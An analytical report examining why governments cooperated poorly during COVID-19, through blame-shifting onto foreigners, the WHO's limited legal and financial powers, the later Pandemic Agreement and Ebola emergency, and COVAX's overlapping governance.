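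The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a policy helps 100 voters and harms 60 others, each by the same amount. If 10 percent of those it helps switch to the government and 20 percent of those it harms switch away, the government gains 10 votes and loses 12, even though the policy did more good than harm.

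Christopher Hood, who studied the same habit among public officials, divided their methods into three groups. Officials can change how events look, for instance by quoting the most flattering figures. They can change who appears responsible, by delegating decisions or naming a scapegoat. They can also choose policies that are hard to criticise, such as those experts recommend. Foreigners are convenient scapegoats because they cannot vote, and international bodies are convenient because they cannot easily retaliate against the governments that fund them.

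A related theory is that leaders start quarrels abroad to distract people from trouble at home. According to Saltzman's *Diversionary Words* (2023), scholars first developed the theory to explain wars. The quarrel can be unrelated to the trouble. For example, a leader caught in a corruption scandal might revive an old border dispute. Blaming foreigners for a pandemic could both distract voters and shift responsibility.

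Amarasinghe (2020), in *Diverting Domestic Turmoil*, studied 190 countries month by month from 1997 to 2014 and found that governments facing turmoil at home tried to divert attention from it, mainly by verbally attacking other countries. It is less clear that this works. Experiments in Japan and Israel suggest that leaders who try to distract voters from a political scandal may fail.

Blame can explain why countries cooperated so little only if three things happened. Bad results at home must have led leaders to attack a foreign target. Leaders must have gained politically from the attack, or at least expected to. And the resulting quarrel must have stopped governments from helping each other in ways they otherwise would have.

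### How the two governments chose their targets

When Trump gave a speech about the virus in March 2020, a photographer noticed that he had replaced "Corona" with "Chinese" in his notes. *‘Don’t defend Trump – attack China’* (Isenstadt, 2020) describes a 57-page memo that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee produced for its candidates on 17 April. In the memo, a party strategist advised candidates to say that China had caused the pandemic by covering it up and that Democrats were "soft on China", and to change the subject to China if asked about Trump's own responsibility. By May, Trump's campaign and its allies were spending millions of dollars on advertisements that accused Joe Biden of being soft on China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

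This is about as clear as evidence of blame avoidance gets, since the strategist recommended attacking China as a substitute for defending the president.

China's central government first blamed its own local officials. It invited the public to report misconduct and the suppression of information, and a state-controlled newspaper criticised the Wuhan city government, according to The Diplomat's *COVID-19 Has Dimmed Xi's Approval Ratings Abroad But Not in China* (2020). On 12 March, a foreign ministry spokesman alleged that the virus might have come from the United States. The Asan Forum's *China's "Wolf Warrior" Diplomacy in the COVID-19 Crisis* calls this a diversionary strategy.

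But by that time infections in China were falling, and much of the criticism was coming from abroad. So bad results at home were probably not the immediate trigger, though China's leaders may have worried that foreign criticism would remind their own people how the outbreak began.

### What the label did to American opinion

*Motivated Reasoning and Blame* (Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the phrase "Chinese virus" changed whom Americans blamed. The researchers recruited people online in late June 2020 and kept 1,439 usable responses. Most participants read one of four short texts about testing. Each text called the disease either "COVID-19" or the "Chinese virus", and gave either the share of people seeking a test who could get one, such as 65 percent, or the share who could not, such as 35 percent. A fifth group read a text with neither the label nor the figures.

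Participants then chose which of five ethnic groups was most responsible for spreading the virus in the United States. Two of the researchers reported on Good Authority, a politics website, that 47 percent of those who had read "Chinese virus" picked Chinese Americans, compared with 39 percent of those who had read "COVID-19". With about 1,150 people in the comparison, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 14 points. The label did not change how much people blamed the Chinese government, which Trump had said was his target. Describing the testing figures more favourably did not improve people's ratings of the Trump administration either.

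The label may even have backfired. When participants wrote in their own words about who had responded badly, those who had read "Chinese virus" wrote more about Trump. Conservatives who read the phrase also wrote more about him, and less about state governments. But Porumbescu and colleagues measured how often people mentioned Trump, and the phrase may have just reminded them of him. Conservatives who read it also held Barack Obama and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in Congress, more responsible. That might have helped Trump, who was running against Obama's vice-president.

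In late March, other researchers had tested more directly whether the label protected the government from blame. They told 1,200 Americans about the spread of the virus, calling it either "COVID-19" or "Chinese virus", and asked how much the federal government was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 49.4 for "COVID-19" and 50.4 for "Chinese virus". Even allowing for chance, the label was very unlikely to have reduced blame by more than 3 points. Liberals and conservatives differed by about 32 points.

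The March experiment also tested whether the label made people see Chinese immigrants as a threat. Some people hide such views, so the researchers asked participants only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Some participants saw three statements, and others saw the same three plus a fourth, that Chinese immigrants damage public health. Participants who had read "COVID-19" agreed with an average of 1.52 statements on the shorter list and 1.66 on the longer one, which implies that about 14 percent agreed with the fourth statement. The figure was 19 percent among those who had read "Chinese virus", but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

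*Harming and Shaming through Naming*, an experiment with 614 people, had a somewhat different result. Participants who read "Chinese virus" in a made-up news report blamed China more. The effect was small compared with the effect of the opinions they already held, according to Grabmeier's *The real-world effects of calling the COVID-19 virus the “Chinese virus”*. Because voters can blame both China and Trump, more blame for China would not have helped him much unless it also meant less blame for him.

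Participants in all three experiments had already heard the phrase many times, so reading it once more may have added little. Conservatives in the June experiment who were not shown the phrase still rated the Chinese government's responsibility at 7.8 out of 10. None of the experiments tested the effect of claiming that Democrats were soft on China, which Republican strategists were counting on at least as much as the name of the virus.

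### Supporters who needed no scapegoat

Graham and Singh (2023), in *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, surveyed about 630 Americans a week from 8 March to 12 April 2020, while Trump was changing his tone. They asked how much various people and groups were to blame for the pandemic. The table shows the trends they estimated, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a lot).

| | Blame of Trump, 8 March | Blame of Trump, 12 April | Blame of China, 8 March | Blame of China, 12 April |
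|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Republicans | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Both Republicans and Democrats blamed Trump more over these weeks, though the increase was much faster among Democrats. Republicans came to blame China only slightly more, and Democrats slightly less. Trump might have been blamed even more without his attacks on China, so these figures don't prove that the attacks failed. But any benefit was too small to stop blame of him from rising.

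Graham and Singh also ran experiments in which people read either encouraging or discouraging facts about the pandemic, with no mention of any politician. In late October 2020, a week before the election, 2,504 people took part. In both parties, those who read the encouraging facts rated the country's performance about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read the discouraging ones. But Republicans who read the encouraging facts held Trump 10 points more responsible than Republicans who read the discouraging ones, while Democrats who read the encouraging facts held him 6 points less responsible. When Graham and Singh repeated the experiment in December 2021 and asked about Biden, Democrats held him more responsible after reading encouraging facts and Republicans held him less responsible, although the differences were smaller.

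A president's supporters tend to excuse him for bad news even if nobody offers them a foreigner to blame. Republicans blamed Trump so little that there was not much blame to shift to China, while Democrats did not want to stop blaming him. Graham and Singh found that people's views of the president's competence predicted this pattern better than the strength of their party loyalty. A new name for the virus was unlikely to change many people's views of his competence.

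### Why leaders may have blamed foreigners anyway

Trump's advisers said their polling showed that attacking China would work, according to a Politico report carried in Daily Pakistan's *Leaked memo says Republican senators being urged to attack China over coronavirus*. Public polls could easily have given the same impression. Pew Research Center's *Americans Fault China for Its Role in the Spread of COVID-19* (2020) found that in the summer of 2020, 78 percent of Americans placed a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the global spread on China's initial handling of the outbreak. But the advisers would have needed an experiment, not a poll showing that voters blame China, to find out whether accusing China makes voters blame the president less.

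An adviser who doubted that attacking China would help the president might still have recommended it. Suppose she thought an attack had a one-in-four chance of raising his support by 2 points and would otherwise lower it by half a point. On average he would gain about 0.1 points, so the attack would be worth trying even though it would probably fail. Any harm to cooperation would fall largely on people in other countries, who can't vote in his election.

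Leaders may also have been following public anger that they did not create. In South Korea, conservative parties called for closing the border and stressed that the virus came from China, while progressive parties warned that this would encourage xenophobia. Song (2023) found that supporters of both camps turned against China anyway.

### China's answers to foreign blame

China responded to blame from abroad in three ways, according to a study of what its leaders and diplomats said and did from late 2019 to mid-2021. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each kind of response probably affected cooperation.

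| Response | Example | Probable effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | China met Southeast Asian foreign ministers in February 2020, and their joint statement praised its "decisive measures" | Small, though praise may have made it harder to ask what had gone wrong |
| Aggressive | After Australia called for an inquiry into the outbreak, China's ambassador hinted that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef | Harmful, because it punished a government for asking questions |
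| "Proactive benevolence" | China sent medical supplies and vaccines abroad and publicised them heavily | Helpful, whatever the motive |

The researchers concluded that these responses worked better at home than abroad. In a 2021 survey of 3,391 Chinese internet users, 78 percent thought China had a favourable image in the world, but polls in rich countries contradicted this. In another survey, published in 2022, 91 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted their government, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

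It is hard to say how much of that trust came from blaming foreigners. China had few deaths in 2020 and 2021, its government controlled the news, and some people may hesitate to criticise the authorities in a survey. Long lockdowns revived discontent in 2022, after the study period.

China's aid had mixed results abroad. Medical supplies and vaccines won it goodwill in Latin America, and European countries that received its help tended to view it more favourably. The governments of Thailand and the Philippines thanked China for its aid, but public opinion of China did not improve much there, partly because opposition groups used problems with the aid to attack their own governments.

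China's aggressive approach backfired more clearly. It worsened the country's reputation in parts of Europe, and Chinese diplomats used it even in friendly countries. When officials in Venezuela spoke of the "Chinese coronavirus", the Chinese embassy there told its critics to "put on a mask and shut up". In June 2021 President Xi told diplomats and state media to soften their tone, which suggests that he was not interested only in approval at home.

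China's case also shows that fear of blame can make a government more helpful, since a country that wants to repair its reputation has a reason to send vaccines abroad. The damage to cooperation therefore depends on how leaders respond to their critics.

### Did blame prevent cooperation?

The most direct evidence that blaming foreigners reduced cooperation is the American refusal to join COVAX in September 2020. DW's *US snubs WHO-led effort for COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reported that a White House spokesman said the country would not be constrained by organisations influenced by "the corrupt World Health Organization and China". The government publicly gave this accusation as its reason for not cooperating, while more than 170 countries were discussing whether to take part.

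But the WHO's role may not have been the real reason the United States stayed out of COVAX. WHYY's *US won’t join WHO-led coronavirus vaccine effort, White House says* describes it as only part of the reason. The United States had already ordered hundreds of millions of doses, so it had little need for COVAX's supply. Governments that accused nobody also bought far more doses than they needed.

Blame did more obvious harm to diplomatic statements. The dispute over the name "Wuhan virus" left the G7 foreign ministers without a joint statement in March. But American officials said the ministers had never planned one, the South China Morning Post reported, and the G7's finance ministers had agreed on a statement just a day earlier. The foreign ministers still discussed supply chains and stressed the importance of supporting the WHO's response, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Readout* (2020).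 The quarrel prevented a show of unity, but it is hard to name any practical help the ministers would have given each other if they had not quarrelled.

The timing is a bigger problem for the explanation. China was withholding information in January, and Germany blocked mask exports on 4 March, before Trump began calling the disease the "Chinese virus". Germany could keep its masks without blaming Italy. Biden dropped Trump's language but still kept scarce doses at home and barred travellers from southern Africa. Blame may help to explain why Trump rejected the WHO and COVAX, but it does little to explain export bans, border closures or hoarding.

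Blame could have done more lasting damage by making it harder for leaders to compromise later. Drawing on two survey experiments and a real event in China, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who complain of foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. *Framing the Origins of COVID-19* cites research in which people became angrier and wanted retribution when they could blame a specific person or group. After mocking the American response for years, China's leaders may have found it embarrassing to accept American vaccines in December 2022.

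An American president could probably have criticised China and still worked with it on vaccines without losing many votes. Pew Research Center (2020) found that in the summer of 2020, 50 percent of respondents wanted to hold China responsible for its part in the outbreak even if that hurt economic ties, while 38 percent preferred to overlook China's part. But on trade, 51 percent preferred a strong economic relationship with China and 46 percent wanted to get tough.

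The weakest part of the explanation is therefore the claim that blame reduced cooperation. There is good evidence that leaders blamed foreigners and expected to benefit, but very little that governments would have cooperated much more if leaders had kept quiet. Research on the wider theory has a similar gap. When Alkon and Logan (2025) set out to study how discontent at home leads to an aggressive foreign policy, they described the mechanisms as "unspecified and untested". Their paper, *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, uses China and the pandemic as a case.

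Officials' efforts to avoid blame probably did the most damage before anyone had blamed foreigners. China's political system rewards local officials for good results, which gives them a reason to hide bad news. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for "spreading rumours" after he warned about the new disease, and higher authorities also played down the outbreak. Officials who feared blame withheld information that every other country needed. This is a much clearer link between blame and failed cooperation than any insult. Governments that later saw the world blame China had another reason to keep quiet about outbreaks of their own.

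## Was the World Health Organization built too weak?

According to the institutional explanation, governments cooperated poorly partly because the WHO, which was meant to coordinate them, was so weak. Officials in Wuhan withheld information that every other country needed, and the WHO could not make them hand it over. It had no right to inspect hospitals and no way to penalise late replies. Most of its money came from donors who were free to stop giving. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which reviewed the response at the request of the WHO's members, called the organisation "under-powered" and its alert system too slow and "too meek".

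### What the WHO could do in 2020

Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, a government that learned of an unusual outbreak had 48 hours to assess whether it was serious, whether it was unexpected, whether it was likely to spread abroad, and whether other countries might respond with travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these questions was yes, the government had to notify the WHO within 24 hours. A single case of SARS, a related disease that spread from China in 2002–03, was enough to require notification.

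The WHO could also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It could ask a government to verify a report, and the government had 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government refused to cooperate, the WHO could tell other countries what it knew, but it could not send investigators without its permission.

The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could declare an international emergency after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. He could then issue non-binding temporary recommendations, for example on travel. A government could go further than he advised if it had scientific grounds and reported any serious disruption to travel or trade within 48 hours. If the WHO thought a measure was unjustified, it could only ask the government to reconsider.

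The WHO's funding also weakened it. Members' compulsory dues for 2020–21 came to about $957 million, roughly a sixth of its $5.8 billion budget. The rest depended on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others, who tied most of their gifts to particular programmes. The WHO therefore had little money it could move freely to a new disease, and a large donor could punish it by giving less.

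### Who broke the rules?

| Date | What happened | What the Regulations required |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO's China office found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority | China should probably have notified the WHO itself |
| 1–3 January 2020 | The WHO asked China to verify the report, and China replied on the third day | A first reply within 24 hours |
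| 2–11 January | State laboratories sequenced the virus but did not publish the result until after Zhang Yongzhen's team had done so | Timely and detailed information, including laboratory results where possible |
| 20 January | China confirmed that the virus spread between people, after it had already infected health workers | The same |
| 22–30 January | The expert committee met and was divided, and Tedros declared an emergency after it met again | No deadline |
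| Early February | The WHO knew of 72 countries with travel restrictions, but only 23 had officially reported them | Scientific grounds, and a report within 48 hours |
| 11 March | Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic | Nothing, because the word had no legal effect |

China's delays did the most harm. Shengjie Lai and colleagues later used a model to estimate that China would have had 95 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted three weeks earlier. The right to inspect might have made the biggest difference during these delays, though earlier information would not have guaranteed earlier action.

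The WHO's own delay mattered less. The Independent Panel thought Tedros could have declared an emergency when the committee first met, eight days before he did. But governments had another 41 days after the declaration, until 11 March, and most of them wasted much of that time. Helen Clark, who co-chaired the panel, called the declaration the loudest alarm the Regulations allowed and said many countries had taken "minimal action" in response, Health Policy Watch reported in *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. The O'Neill Institute adds that when governments did act, they acted alone.

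Rich countries broke the rules too. On 30 January the WHO advised against travel and trade restrictions, and the next day the United States announced it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Such a ban could be legal if the government had evidence for it, and the WHO's advice may have been too relaxed for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The missing reports are harder to defend, because filing one took almost no effort.

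Governments had also neglected the rules long before the pandemic. The Regulations gave them until 2012 to build basic systems for detecting and reporting outbreaks, but by 2014 only 64 countries claimed to have done so. According to WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), an official review therefore put more weight on governments' failure to carry out the Regulations than on how they were designed. But the two are hard to separate, because the design included no penalties for governments that failed to comply.

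### Why the WHO gets blamed either way

Johnson explains the WHO's position with the idea of insulation, which is how well an organisation is protected from its members' attempts to monitor, steer or reverse what it does. A well-insulated body might have its own income and no member with a veto. Its staff can follow the evidence, but they can also waste money, fight over responsibilities or pursue their own goals, and governments can do little about it. The organisation then seems unaccountable, and unhappy members start looking for a substitute.

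Members can easily interfere with a poorly insulated body, so it may favour the strongest of them. If two powerful members disagree, each can use money or access to sway the organisation, and whichever loses will accuse it of bias.

In 2020 the WHO was in this second position. It needed China's permission to see what was happening in Wuhan and American money to operate. Tedros praised China's openness in public, while WHO staff complained in private that China was telling them too little, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. The praise may have worked, since an international team did visit China in mid-February. But it also gave President Trump a reason to say that China controlled the WHO, and he suspended American payments. More than 100 countries backed an EU call for an independent investigation.

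The WHO was bolder during SARS than during COVID-19, even though it had less legal power then, because the rules in force did not cover SARS. Its director-general at the time, Gro Harlem Brundtland, openly criticised China, and the WHO advised travellers to avoid Beijing, Hong Kong and Toronto, which infuriated Canadian officials.

Johnson's argument explains well why the WHO attracts criticism, but it doesn't show that the criticism is wrong or that a different design would have produced more cooperation. If an organisation gets blamed however much insulation it has, we can learn very little from the blame about whether it has too much or too little.

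### Did governments want a weak WHO?

The most serious objection to the institutional explanation is that governments chose the WHO's weak design. After SARS, the WHO's staff drafted new Regulations that would have made its bolder methods official. Johnson, citing the journalist Stephen Buranyi, names Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia among the members that stopped the WHO from getting real power over governments that broke the rules. If governments keep an organisation weak because they do not want to be bound, its weakness results from their unwillingness to cooperate, and giving it more power on paper would change little because they would ignore it or leave.

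In 1996, George Downs and colleagues similarly argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. When a treaty requires a lot, states need some way to punish cheats, and they accept such enforcement only if they want the result badly enough. Governments have accepted inspectors for chemical weapons and nuclear material, so they don't oppose inspection in principle.

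But a few governments can keep a body weak even if most would prefer a strong one. Suppose that each time a dangerous disease appeared, a right to inspect outbreaks would benefit every other country by 2 units and harm the country where it appeared by 100, through embarrassment and lost trade. A country with a 1 in 194 chance of being the source would expect to gain about 2 units and lose about 0.5, so it should favour inspections. A country with a 5 percent chance would expect to gain 1.9 and lose 5, so it should oppose them. Members adopted the Regulations by consensus, which gave the most reluctant governments a lot of influence. The weak rules of 2005 are therefore good evidence that some large countries did not want to be bound, but weaker evidence about the rest.

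Rules can also influence governments without forcing them. For example, reporting an outbreak might cost a government 10 in lost trade and bring foreign help worth 3, for a net loss of 7. If it hides the outbreak and the world finds out, it loses the same 10 in trade plus 5 in trust. With these numbers, the government would do better to report if it thinks the chance of being found out is above 47 percent. The WHO's right to use unofficial sources raises that chance, even though the WHO cannot punish anyone.

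The first known SARS patients fell ill in November 2002, and China did not report the disease to the WHO until February 2003. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019, and the WHO was asking China about them on 1 January 2020. The internet and better laboratories probably explain much of the faster response, but the rules adopted after SARS let the WHO act on what it found.

By the same calculation, travel bans weaken the duty to report. If other countries' bans double the lost trade to 20, the government loses 17 by reporting and 25 by being caught, so it is better off reporting only if it expects a better than 68 percent chance of being found out. Each government that ignored the WHO's travel advice slightly weakened the reporting rule for the next outbreak.

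The EU is another test of how much stronger institutions help. EU law restricts export bans between members, and the Commission can take governments to court, which is far more power than the WHO has. These powers did not stop members from banning mask exports in March 2020, but the bans between members ended within weeks. EU countries also have more interests in common than the WHO's members do, so their institutions were not the only reason the bans ended quickly.

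### The new rules meet Ebola

Governments had a chance to change the WHO's design after the pandemic. If its weakness was mainly an oversight, we would expect them to have strengthened it after seeing the harm that weakness did, whereas if they had kept it weak on purpose, we would expect them to have avoided penalties again.

The amended International Health Regulations, which took effect in September 2025, create a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to help governments carry out the rules. They do not let the WHO inspect a country without its consent or punish it for breaking the rules, and the United States rejected the amendments anyway.

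On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared the first emergency under the new rules, over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), he was the first director-general to declare an emergency before the expert committee had met. By that measure, the alarm system was faster than in 2020.

Governments' travel policies had changed less. PAHO (2026), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, published the advice that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade. The temporary recommendations in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) also advised against refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. But by 1 June the United States, Canada, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain had barred some of these travellers, according to a Reuters list in Sunday Times' *Countries tighten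 travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). KLM cancelled flights to Uganda because of other countries' rules on people who had been there, including KLM's own crew.

On the other hand, an EU committee decided that even screening passengers was unnecessary, and Kenya, Zambia and India screened travellers instead of banning them. Five bans is also far fewer than the roughly 160 in 2020. The new rules don't deserve most of the credit for that difference, because Ebola spreads much less easily than COVID-19 and few countries felt threatened.

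The outbreak also suggests that money can matter as much as legal power. Völkerrechtsblog links the slow detection of the disease to the cancellation of about 80 percent of American global health awards, which put thousands of community health workers out of work. The WHO had cut programmes in both countries after losing its largest donor. By 24 November, Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Fighting in the area and the lack of an approved vaccine would have made this outbreak hard to stop under any rules.

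Members have done more to fix the WHO's funding than its powers. They have raised their dues by 20 percent twice since the pandemic, a total increase of 44 percent. Dues at that level would cover about a third of a $4.2 billion budget, or about a quarter without the American share. That should make the WHO less dependent on its donors, although dues cover more of the budget partly because the budget has shrunk.

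### A treaty waiting for its annex

The WHO's members spent three years negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. In May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly, where all members are represented, approved it by 124 votes to 0 with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. The text states that the WHO cannot change national laws or order travel bans or vaccine mandates. According to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, the health policy scholar Matthew Kavanagh complained that rich countries had turned some key requirements into suggestions.

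The Agreement is not yet in force because members put off its hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and drugs they make during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that share donated.

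That would have made a big difference in 2021. A fifth of the doses used in the first year would have been about 1.8 billion, enough to give two doses to everyone in low-income countries.

Rich countries have accepted the 20 percent in principle, so the dispute is mainly over how to guarantee it. Poorer countries fear that once a sequence is public, companies will have what they need and no reason to give anything back. The Africa Group therefore wants the data to stay with the country or region that found the pathogen, and companies to sign a contract with the WHO before seeing it. The EU prefers open databases and opposes such contracts. Its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, dismissed the demand as a "transactional approach" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied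 a week later that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

Both sides drew a valid lesson from COVID-19. Scientists used the published genome to start on vaccines, and contracts might have delayed them. But the countries that shared their data had no claim on the vaccines that followed.

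The trade also has a precedent in influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them. Four years later the WHO's members agreed on a system in which companies sign contracts promising vaccines in return for virus samples. The system works partly because vaccine makers need samples from the WHO's flu laboratories every year. That would be hard to copy for a new virus, which companies could get from any country it had reached.

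For this reason, Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding data gives countries little leverage. Love, who runs a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, would keep the data open and make companies accept the sharing rules before they could sell their products. A legal adviser to the Third World Network, an advocacy group, objects in NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026) that poorer countries would lose their bargaining power if companies could use the data before signing anything. Love's plan also depends on governments being willing to keep a vaccine off the market until its maker signs, and few would dare to do that while their own citizens were dying.

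The two sides also disagree about when the benefits should start. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026, Third World Network), some rich countries want access to pathogens that cause international emergencies short of a pandemic, without promising products in return. The Ebola outbreak is such an emergency, since Tedros decided that it was not a pandemic emergency. Under those terms, Congo could share its samples promptly and have no guaranteed claim on a vaccine made from them. The EU worries that a country might find a dangerous pathogen and not report it, and rich countries want any country that finds one to notify the WHO within 24 hours.

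Even a strict contract would bind only the company. A government could still stop the WHO's 20 percent from leaving its territory, as India and the EU did with vaccines in 2021. The Agreement's wording on export curbs is much the same as that of the G20's promise of March 2020, which did little to prevent them.

The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November 2026 with progress on access and benefits but no deal, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members plan three more rounds before the Assembly meets in May 2027. The United States is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data, which could give them less reason to join a common system. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May, 60 countries must still ratify the Agreement before it takes effect, so it is unlikely to apply to any outbreak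 before 2028.

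## Did too many overlapping health bodies weaken the response?

The WHO was one of many organisations involved in the pandemic response. *A pandemic of voluntarism* (Seitz, 2023), a critical briefing for development charities, reports that researchers had counted more than 200 organisations in global health by 2018. Some scholars and campaigners think having so many was itself harmful, because none had the authority to settle disputes among the others.

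### Many bodies and no ranking

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) coined the term "regime complex" for institutions that overlap in this way. Its example was the ownership of seeds and plant genes. A treaty on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food agency, a network of crop research centres, the WTO and a convention on biodiversity all played a part in governing it, and nothing established whose rules took priority. A national court can usually decide between two conflicting laws, but no court has authority over both the WTO and the WHO.

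Overlap could weaken cooperation by letting governments take an issue to whichever body is most likely to side with them, which scholars call forum shopping. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) points out that this tends to favour rich countries, which can afford lawyers and delegations everywhere. Overlap also makes it unclear who is responsible. Leaders can take credit for joining a body and blame it when it fails, and the bodies can blame one another. The bodies may also compete for the same donors' money, and some tasks may belong to none of them.

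But overlap also has advantages. Founding a new body is often easier than reforming an old one, and the new body can attract donors who dislike the old one. Several bodies can try different methods, and a group of willing governments can go ahead without everyone's agreement. Having several bodies can also limit the damage when a major funder withdraws. When the United States suspended its payments to the WHO in April 2020, Gavi and CEPI still had their own boards and budgets.

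### Who ran the ACT-Accelerator

The European Commission, France, the WHO and the Gates Foundation, a large private funder of global health, launched the ACT-Accelerator on 24 April 2020, 44 days after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic. They could act this quickly because they divided the work among existing organisations. Gavi, CEPI and the WHO led on vaccines through COVAX, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, handled deliveries. Other agencies led on tests, treatments and health systems.

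Moving that quickly meant less consultation. Kavanagh and Singh, in *Legal Paradigms and the Politics of Global COVID-19 Vaccine Access*, describe an early structure built around ten high-income governments, private foundations and the WHO, with drug companies involved from the start. Governments of poorer countries joined later. African leaders complained that nobody had properly consulted them before COVAX set its first target of vaccinating 20 percent of each member's population. They wanted to vaccinate far more. A council of governments began meeting in September 2020, but it was mainly advisory.

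COVAX had no board or budget of its own. By June 2021, about 80 percent of the money donated to it had gone to Gavi and 13 percent to CEPI. The chairs of the Gavi and CEPI boards jointly led COVAX's main decision-making meeting, but each answered to a separate board.

### How pooled buying was meant to work

In mid-2020, nobody knew which vaccines would succeed. COVAX planned to order many candidates at once and share the successful ones among its members. Richer members would pay for their own doses in advance, while donors would pay for doses for 92 lower-income economies through a fund, the Advance Market Commitment. By ordering together, members hoped to get lower prices and encourage companies to build more factories. COVAX aimed to have 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. After every member had enough for 20 percent of its people, further doses would go where the need was greatest.

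For a rich country, the main attraction of pooling vaccine orders was insurance against candidates failing. Suppose each candidate has a 50 percent chance of working, independently of the others. A country that can afford to order only one has a 50 percent chance of getting a vaccine that works, and joining a pool that orders nine raises that to 99.8 percent. A rich country that orders six by itself already has a 98.4 percent chance, so the pool adds little. Real candidates often shared a technology and could fail together, which would make the pool less valuable to everyone.

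COVAX let its richer members sign their own vaccine contracts as well, because most would probably have stayed out if they had been made to choose. It initially offered enough doses for only a fifth of their people. By the end of 2020, 190 economies had agreed to take part. But every separate contract competed with COVAX for the same factories, and no law required manufacturers to fill COVAX's orders first. Governments that had paid for vaccine research did not make companies reserve doses for COVAX either.

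### What COVAX delivered

Seitz reports that manufacturers had agreed to deliver 17.5 billion doses worldwide by the end of 2021, of which COVAX's share was 2.8 billion, or 16 percent. COVAX had little success with the companies whose vaccines rich countries most wanted. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX less than 2 percent of its supply. By November 2021 Moderna had promised COVAX 34 million doses and delivered none.

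*COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) used UNICEF's records to work out what arrived in the first year.

| | Doses |
|---|---|
| COVAX's original target for 2021 | 2 billion |
| Delivered by COVAX in 2021 | 910 million |
| Part of that total donated by governments | 543 million |
| Remainder, bought by COVAX | 367 million |
| Used worldwide in 2021, from all sources | 9.25 billion |

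Even counting donations, COVAX delivered only about a third as many doses as its share of 2.8 billion. Worldwide, people received more than half as many doses as manufacturers had agreed to deliver. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different counts, but it fits Seitz's claim that companies served their direct customers before COVAX.

The donations helped less than one would expect from their number. More than half of the doses donated to COVAX in 2021 arrived in the last six weeks of the year, and the head of the WHO said two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months of shelf life left. Britain had delivered 22 percent of its pledge and the United States 43 percent, while only Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered everything. Some donors also chose which countries would receive their doses, although COVAX had asked them not to. That let them pursue their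 own diplomacy through a scheme designed to divide vaccines by need.

COVAX closed on 31 December 2023, having supplied nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies, according to Gavi (2023). It reached roughly its original target about two years later than planned. Still, it supplied 74 percent of the doses that low-income countries received, and 52 of the 92 lower-income economies got more than half of their vaccine from it. COVAX's partners cite an estimate that its doses averted at least 2.7 million deaths in those 92 economies. Any such estimate depends on how many doses these economies would have obtained without COVAX, which nobody knows.

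A Gavi update to its board shows that about 1.76 billion of the doses went to lower-income members. So COVAX became mostly an aid programme instead of the joint purchasing scheme for rich and poor countries that its founders had planned. Down To Earth, citing *The Lancet*, reported that COVAX also ended with billions of dollars unspent. That money would have been very useful in 2020, but it was left over once vaccines were plentiful.

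### Who was responsible?

Gavi and CEPI are public-private partnerships (PPPs), in which governments share decisions with companies and foundations. COVAX joined several of these together, so de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng call it a "super PPP" and compare it to a set of Russian dolls. They argue that the problem was both outside pressure and COVAX's own design, which gave rich governments and companies too much power and left COVAX with no way to stop its partners from undermining it.

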